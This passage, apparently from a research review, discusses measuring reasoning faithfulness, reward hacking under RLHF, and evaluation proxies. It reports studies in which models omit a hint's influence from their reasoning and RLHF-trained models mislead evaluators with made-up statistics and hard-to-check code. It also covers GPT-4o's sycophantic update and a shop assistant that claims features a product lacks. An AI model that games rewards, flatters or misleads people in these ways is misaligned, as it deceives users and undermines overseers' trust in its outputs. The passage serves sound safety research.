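Hint tests depend on someone deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and this decision turns out to matter a great deal. In March 2026, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. He ran three classifiers on the same reasoning text:

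- a list of 38 search patterns, which catch phrases such as "the professor suggested"
- the same patterns, plus a vote by three judge models on the cases that the patterns missed
- Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer or only came up in passing

The table shows the share of cases that each classifier counted as faithful:

| Model | Patterns | Patterns plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
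|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the patterns and vote but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young cites a 39% rate for DeepSeek-R1 from Chen, Benton and colleagues' 2025 study of reasoning models. That study used a different prompt, model version and classifier, so its lower figure doesn't mean the model has since become more faithful.

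(The overall rate for the patterns may be wrong. The paper also breaks the results down by type of hint, and the pattern rates in that breakdown average about 82%, not 74.4%. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent.)

The classifiers' rates differ most for hints that state someone's opinion. The patterns and vote counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9%. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrived at B. The patterns detect the mention of the professor's suggestion and count the case as faithful. Claude marks it unfaithful because it takes the analysis as a sign that the model reached B independently of the hint.

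Young considers both readings defensible. However, in every case in his data, the model had given a different answer without the hint. A claim to have reached B independently is therefore probably false, and a reader who believed it would be misled about the professor's influence. This supports the stricter verdict, but not Claude's reasoning for it. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is usually right.

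### When leaving out an influence is acceptable

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling an explanation unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. A model's answer results from a vast number of calculations, so any short explanation must leave some out. They argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly argued in 2020 that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable because explanations simplify, and that researchers should instead measure how faithful an explanation is.

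To support their objection, Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. By these tests, much of the reasoning had affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

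But reasoning can affect a model's answer and still mislead readers about what led to that answer. In the court example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to write that courts often strike such bans down, and that sentence may then have led it to choose B. If so, a reader would correctly learn that the model relied on a claim about courts, but not why the model made the claim. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this indirect effect, in which part of a hint's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

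They also had the models answer each question many times, on the theory that an incomplete explanation will sometimes include the hint. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with the tags and black squares. Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt has a chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

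1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (p = 0.13), the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts (k = 16) mentions it is 0.89. A user normally sees one attempt, which in this case would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. A developer who monitors a model for misconduct may learn a lot from the traces that mention it, as long as nobody treats the absence of a mention as proof that no misconduct occurred.

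### Consistency with other outputs

The tests on inputs, hints and reasoning steps mostly compare a model's outputs with each other, so a model could do well on them by being consistent. For example, two models might classify court rulings, one by using what it has learned about the meaning of "upheld" and the other by looking up phrases in a memorised list. If both gave the same answer for every edited article and the same explanation, "The article reports that the court upheld the ban," no test of their outputs could distinguish them, even though they reach their answers differently.

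The problem would not arise if two models made the same predictions only when they reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the research but do not defend it themselves. The memorised-list example suggests that it is often false.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see self-consistency as a goal worth training for. They consider a model's self-description faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour on other inputs. This standard is probably enough for a company that wants to predict how its model will handle the next article, but it is less helpful to a safety researcher who suspects that the model behaves differently in situations the tests don't cover.

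### Whether explanations help people notice wrong answers

Most users just want to know whether to believe the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who saw ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' own confidence distinguished them much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

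Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, May 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and received a small bonus for every correct judgement.

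One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers defined false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
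| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues report in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their table, false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Reasoning traces made people more willing to accept right answers but had almost no effect on how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased how often people accepted wrong answers, by about four percentage points.

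Two-sided arguments, for and against, helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, and they tied with the full traces for overall accuracy, at 60.4%. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues describe two-sided arguments as the only explanation that improved both acceptance rates, but the summaries also improved both, by smaller margins. Recommending two-sided arguments to developers would require a larger study.

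The helpfulness ratings illustrate Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they preferred the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after the fact to support DeepSeek-R1's answer. The trace, the only text in the study that R1 had produced on the way to its answer, got the lowest rating.

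Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct in only 55.8% of cases when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Finding a trace helpful seems to make people more likely to trust an answer, but no better at judging whether it is correct.

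### Putting internal states into words

Another approach is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent its current state. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have developed natural language autoencoders, which turn these numbers into English. Šekrst and Geld describe the method in their October 2026 paper:

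1. A modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. A second modified copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

If h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

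1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. Suppose the verbaliser produces "A passage about a court upholding a ban; the model is taking the ruling from the article." The words about the court and the ban may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. Replacing "from the article" with "from memory" would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstructed activation. A reader wants to know whether the model used the article, but nothing in the training checks this.

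Researchers can test this kind of claim by changing the model's internal features. In earlier research, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is evidence that the Texas feature played a part in the original answer.

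The developers' data give the argument some support. When they deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related topic harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. A description therefore gets some credit for false claims that are close to the truth. The trends were noisy, though, and the experiment didn't cover claims about the model's processing. Šekrst and Geld rely on reasoning and idealised examples, so it remains unknown how often a false account of a state's role gets a good score.

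The developers don't treat the score as proof either. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any specific claim by other means. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activation, and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

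Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are weakest on the questions where the tool is most needed, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. The developers showed that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use and responds to steering. However, the checks would give the same results if that state represented the artificial style of test prompts instead of a belief about being tested.

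They propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that describes its role, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. In the court example, a researcher could change "from the article" to "from memory" in the description, steer the model with the resulting difference, and edit the ruling in the article. If the original description was right, the model's answer should follow the edited article without steering, and do so less often with steering.

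## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Most of the tests so far measured a proxy on outputs that nobody had selected for a high score. When a developer uses the proxy to choose between outputs, or trains a model to raise its score, the outputs change, and the proxy is usually less accurate on the new ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 case in which a summarisation model trained to maximise ROUGE scored highly but produced barely readable summaries.

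This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Maier, Maier and David, 2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously*). The "target" here is the proxy, not the property people care about. The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure gets or whether the property still improves. Both depend on what the proxy's errors look like.

### Picking the best of 16

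Suppose a model writes 16 summaries of the court's ruling, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score from a faithfulness checker. Let T be a summary's real faithfulness, E the checker's error and P the score:

P = T + E

Assume that T and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add up to 2, so P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

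The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The winning summary's score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Since T and E contribute equally to the variation in P, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

average of T, given P = P / 2

The winner's real faithfulness averages about 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error in its favour. The checker's error averages zero over all 16 summaries, so the bias comes from using its scores to pick a winner.

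More generally, if the proxy and the target have a correlation of ρ, picking the one with the highest proxy score out of 16 raises the target by 1.77ρ standard deviations. Here ρ is 0.71. In Maynez and colleagues' test, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.20 with faithfulness, and selecting with a proxy that weak would raise the target by only 0.35 standard deviations.

In this simple model, more selection always helps, though the score exaggerates the improvement more and more. That changes if the error has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are less rare than a bell curve implies. Suppose that one summary in 100 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score, like the filler phrases that raised some checkers' scores. The trick may be harmless, or it may trade off against the target, for example by replacing real content and lowering faithfulness by 3 points. (The score still rises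 by 10 overall.)

| Summaries to choose from | Winner's score, no trick | Faithfulness, no trick | Faithfulness, harmless trick | Faithfulness, harmful trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.93 | −0.49 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −2.19 |

With four summaries, the trick rarely turns up. With 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one summary contains it, and a summary with the trick almost always beats the others. With the harmful trick, the winner's faithfulness peaks when the developer chooses from about nine summaries, and by 64 the winner is less faithful than a summary picked at random. But the winner's proxy score keeps rising, to an average of 10.4 with 256 summaries.

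(If the developer chose from many thousands of summaries, plenty would contain the trick and would compete on faithfulness again, so the last two columns would recover. They wouldn't recover if there were always a rarer and bigger trick to find.)

Maier and colleagues describe recent proofs about the general case. If the target has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring candidates falls to zero and then becomes negative. Once it is negative, further optimisation does harm. The proofs cover only certain families of distributions.

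Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences are so complex that a proxy leaves out many things, and the error can grow in any of them. They add that nobody can tell in advance where the harm will start. Both points are reasonable, but not knowing the shape of the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. Finding out whether it is heavy requires experiments.

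### From choosing outputs to training a model

Developers can also build the selection into the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps:

1. People compare or rate a model's outputs.
2. A reward model learns to predict their judgements.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that it more often writes outputs with a high predicted reward.

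The reward model is a proxy for human ratings, which are themselves a proxy for quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "reward hacking" for cases where training raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. They also set out the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

training objective = average reward − β · KL

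KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the gap grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a synthetic "gold" reward, treating one reward model's scores as the truth. According to the summary in Sahoo and Shenk's *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true reward rose, peaked and then fell as KL increased, while the proxy reward kept rising. The last column of the table above follows the same pattern. With the gold reward, the researchers could trace the whole curve, but they couldn't tell whether real readers would have found the later outputs worse.

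### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk ran a small experiment of their own with a deliberately crude proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for looking like a lawyer:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at 3 in either direction. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored whether it did so and whether the answer was right. These are the results on 320 new questions:

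| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

During training, the proxy rose steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded, but did not train on, a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The true reward stayed close to zero throughout.

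A developer who watched only this average would have seen little change, although the trained model had almost stopped answering. By this scoring, the original model would get about 0.10 on the test questions (50% right minus 40% wrong) and the trained model about 0.04. A model that guesses and one that never answers both score about zero.

The collapse may simply be due to truncation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the length reward kept increasing up to about 308 words. The model learned to fill the available space, so the answer line, which had to come last, was probably often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would show which explanation is correct.

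The 65.7% in the bottom row isn't good evidence that the model's legal ability survived, because it is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, which represents one right answer out of five.

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that not answering is the best strategy under this kind of reward, but it doesn't fully establish this. They assume that adding an answer line doesn't affect the other features, so a long essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns just as much as the same essay without it. The reward penalises short responses rather than answers. Leaving out the answer earns more only when the response reaches the token limit, because an answer line then takes up space that could have earned more reward.

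A diagnostic score designed to detect empty legal style also failed. It depended almost entirely on response length, which training had pushed to the limit, so nearly every response got the same score. The paper concludes that a measure for detecting reward hacking shouldn't share features with the reward.

The experiment used one model, one random seed and a reward no sensible developer would choose. It shows the mechanism clearly but gives little idea of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

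### Errors that became harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested more realistic rewards, and they had people judge the results. They wanted to know whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing even when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks for which they could look up the right answer:

- For question answering, they took questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY and kept two options for each, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it.
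- For programming, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF with three rewards. One reward model for question answering was trained on judgments from people who evaluated arguments about such questions without a time limit, and another was trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

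The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

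Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task. The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and could consult the passage or run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

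| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain their increase.

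Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the reward, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. The evaluators used the full three minutes for each question and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase either.

The evaluators' comments suggest that the question-answering model's arguments became more consistent after RLHF, and its invented evidence more convincing. Before RLHF, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. In one case after RLHF, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

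The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer functions, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught its error quickly because the code was clear.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code. But the approach did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, so success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that training produces by accident.

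### How far the result generalises

The time limit probably matters a lot. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument, and people tend to trust confident text when they can't check it. A lawyer with an afternoon to check a memo would presumably catch more errors. But many of the people whose votes train reward models spend even less time, so the limit is realistic for that kind of evaluation.

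The question-answering model may have had little chance to become more accurate. The paper lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input in the training data, not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had to guess most answers and invent its evidence, so the easiest way to increase the reward was to learn to argue better. The list may be incomplete, because the paper also describes arguments that quote the passage. A model that can read the passage might become more accurate and also argue better.

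The programming result is also less "unintended" than the others. The researchers chose a reward that ignored the harder tests, and the model unsurprisingly learned to pass only the easy ones. Still, the reward resembled what people did, and the programs fooled evaluators whose tests the model had never seen.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability or ask for anything more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. The models are also small and several generations old. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

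### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial product had a related problem in April 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The company initially thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

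Before the launch, the update went through three kinds of checks that bore on its behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the good numbers over the testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

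The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the A/B test then counts it as an improvement. Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic score failed for a similar reason. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

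The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early trial phase, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

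This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, published a week after the launch, and it includes no data. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, the episode shows that a large developer's quantitative checks could all give good results for a version it withdrew within days.

### Pleasing the customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had more control over what they measured in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it.

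They turned this idea into a number, the Bullshit Index. For each statement, p is the probability that the model assigns to its being true when asked a multiple-choice question. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells them that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's own probabilities, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite would also get 0, because lying requires keeping track of the truth.)

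For example, suppose a shopping assistant claims that half of the products have a feature. The average p is 0.8 for those products and 0.3 for the rest, and σ is 0.3. Then r is 0.5/0.3 × 0.5, or 0.83, and the index is 0.17. If the assistant starts recommending nearly everything, q might rise to 0.9, and the average p might be 0.57 for the products it says have the feature and 0.40 for the rest. The index is then about 0.83, although the model's probabilities haven't changed overall.

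Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In their simulated shop, a customer asks for a product with a particular feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest item either confirms the feature, rules it out or doesn't mention it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature:

| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
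|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, when the assistant had information that the item lacked the feature, it still told customers about two thirds of the time that the item had it. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. Satisfaction also improved, and more than 80% of responses got a perfect rating.

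The table is the strongest evidence in the paper because each claim has a known right answer. The index is weaker evidence, since the probability a model gives in a multiple-choice test is only a proxy for what it has stored. The index can also rise because a model makes nearly the same claim every time.

Liang and colleagues also had a judge model count vaguer faults, such as empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These became more common, but people hardly agreed on what counted (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop but by only 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Training on immediate satisfaction in a shop is close to a worst case, because a customer can't tell whether the feature exists until the product arrives.

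### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised for whether people changed their minds, rather than for how they felt, as in the shop. The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with a language model, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's. A model with web search then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

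One of their methods is almost exactly the best-of-16 procedure. They trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The table shows this and three other comparisons, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
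| Reward model picks the reply (open Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (same models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of other strategies (GPT-4o, March 2025) | Most persuasive prompt | −16 |

With the prompt in the last row, which asked the model to argue with information, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but models that made more claims got a larger share of them wrong. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, a conversation contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

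The false claims don't seem to have added to the persuasive effect. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims, which suggests that a developer could check the facts and still keep much of the persuasive effect.

According to the abstract, the methods that increased persuasion also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This is true of prompting and the reward model, but among models with identical chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, by about two claims in 100. The larger drop between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how their training differed.

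### Better rewards, penalties and stopping early

Optimising a proxy often improves the target. In the best-of-16 example, the winner was 1.25 standard deviations more faithful than an average summary. Preference training also made one of Feuer and colleagues' models clearly safer, although the model lost some knowledge. Gans (2026) similarly concludes from theory, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, that RLHF helps when the learned reward matches true quality but can amplify any mismatch.

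Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a better reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. This time correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Because the same training method had quite different effects depending on the reward, reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the misleading answers.

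However, the improvement in question answering is partly an artefact of counting "unsure" as a rejection. Evaluators often chose "unsure" because the reward did not depend on the model's arguments, which remained unconvincing. They were misled less often, but were not necessarily better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On programming, they did become more confident and better calibrated.

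Rewarding correct final answers isn't always enough, either. In Khan and Bhuyan's study, it left search agents no better at citing the right passage. For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correctness, but it would have to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their proxy, while the trained model averaged about 1.0, so a short, correct answer would need a bonus of roughly 2 points to match that average.

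The KL penalty limits the damage in a different way. In theory, the best model under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Applied to the court summaries with the harmful trick, this gives:

| β | Gain in faithfulness from ordinary selection | Share of summaries with the trick | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
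| 5 | 0.2 | 7% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | −1.30 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.6% | −1.99 |

A strong penalty limits both the trick and the ordinary improvement. Picking the best of nine summaries would do better here, with an average faithfulness of 0.70. This method can make any output at most nine times as likely as before, whereas under the exponential formula that multiple keeps growing with the reward. Choosing from a modest number of outputs is therefore a fairly safe way to use a proxy that may have a few very large errors, though the developer has to generate outputs that are then discarded.

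Another option is to stop training early, which Maier and colleagues recommend to leave a safety margin. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the proxy had barely started to climb. A developer who waited for the proxy to level off would have stopped far too late. Checking a small set of answers against gold labels every few steps would have revealed the fall within the first tenth of the training run.

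## Testing a proxy and correcting its errors

Gold labels can help developers decide when to stop training. Even a small sample can also show which decisions a proxy is good enough for, and developers can sometimes use it to correct the proxy's scores. A single correlation between the proxy and the labels isn't enough for these last two purposes.

### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

A proxy can rank systems correctly and still be nearly useless on single outputs. Suppose a judge model passes 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, whichever system wrote them. Its verdict on any one answer is hardly better than a coin toss. But a system that is right 70% of the time has a pass rate of 52%, and one that is right 60% of the time has 51%. With about 20,000 answers from each system, the judge would usually rank them correctly, though its pass rates would still be no use for reporting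 how accurate either system is.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found a milder gap of this kind in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports. A judge model scores each report on its coverage of expected points, its relevance, and the precision and recall of its citations. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, on 200 questions. Two experts ranked each set of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes.

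The table shows Kendall's correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' rankings. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| | All comparisons | Comparisons on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Averages for the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Averages without one system, Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

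The correlation is higher for systems because averaging cancels much of the noise, as it did with the crowd votes. With only six systems, though, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.40. The bottom row, which leaves out Elicit, is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping the worst-fitting system nearly always raises a correlation. Hwang and colleagues do have a possible reason for Elicit's poor fit. They converted all reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's less appealing to the experts.

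Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When the researchers compared only a strong, a middling and a weak system, experts agreed substantially more with each other and with the judge. A benchmark's developers can therefore report higher agreement by testing it on systems that are easy to tell apart.

Model size can also inflate correlations across systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that estimates of a supposed capability often turn out to be proxies for size. If larger models write more fluently and also make fewer errors, a fluency score will correlate with accuracy across models, even if it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one by the same model. Comparing models of similar size would help expose this effect.

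### A reversed ranking

The opposite failure is also possible. A judge can be right about most answers and still put two systems in the wrong order, if it is more lenient towards one system's mistakes. Suppose it passes 95% of right answers from both systems, but 20% of System A's wrong answers and 60% of System B's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 100 | 70 | 60 |
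| Right answers that pass | 66.5 | 57 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 6 | 24 |
| Score | 72.5% | 81% |

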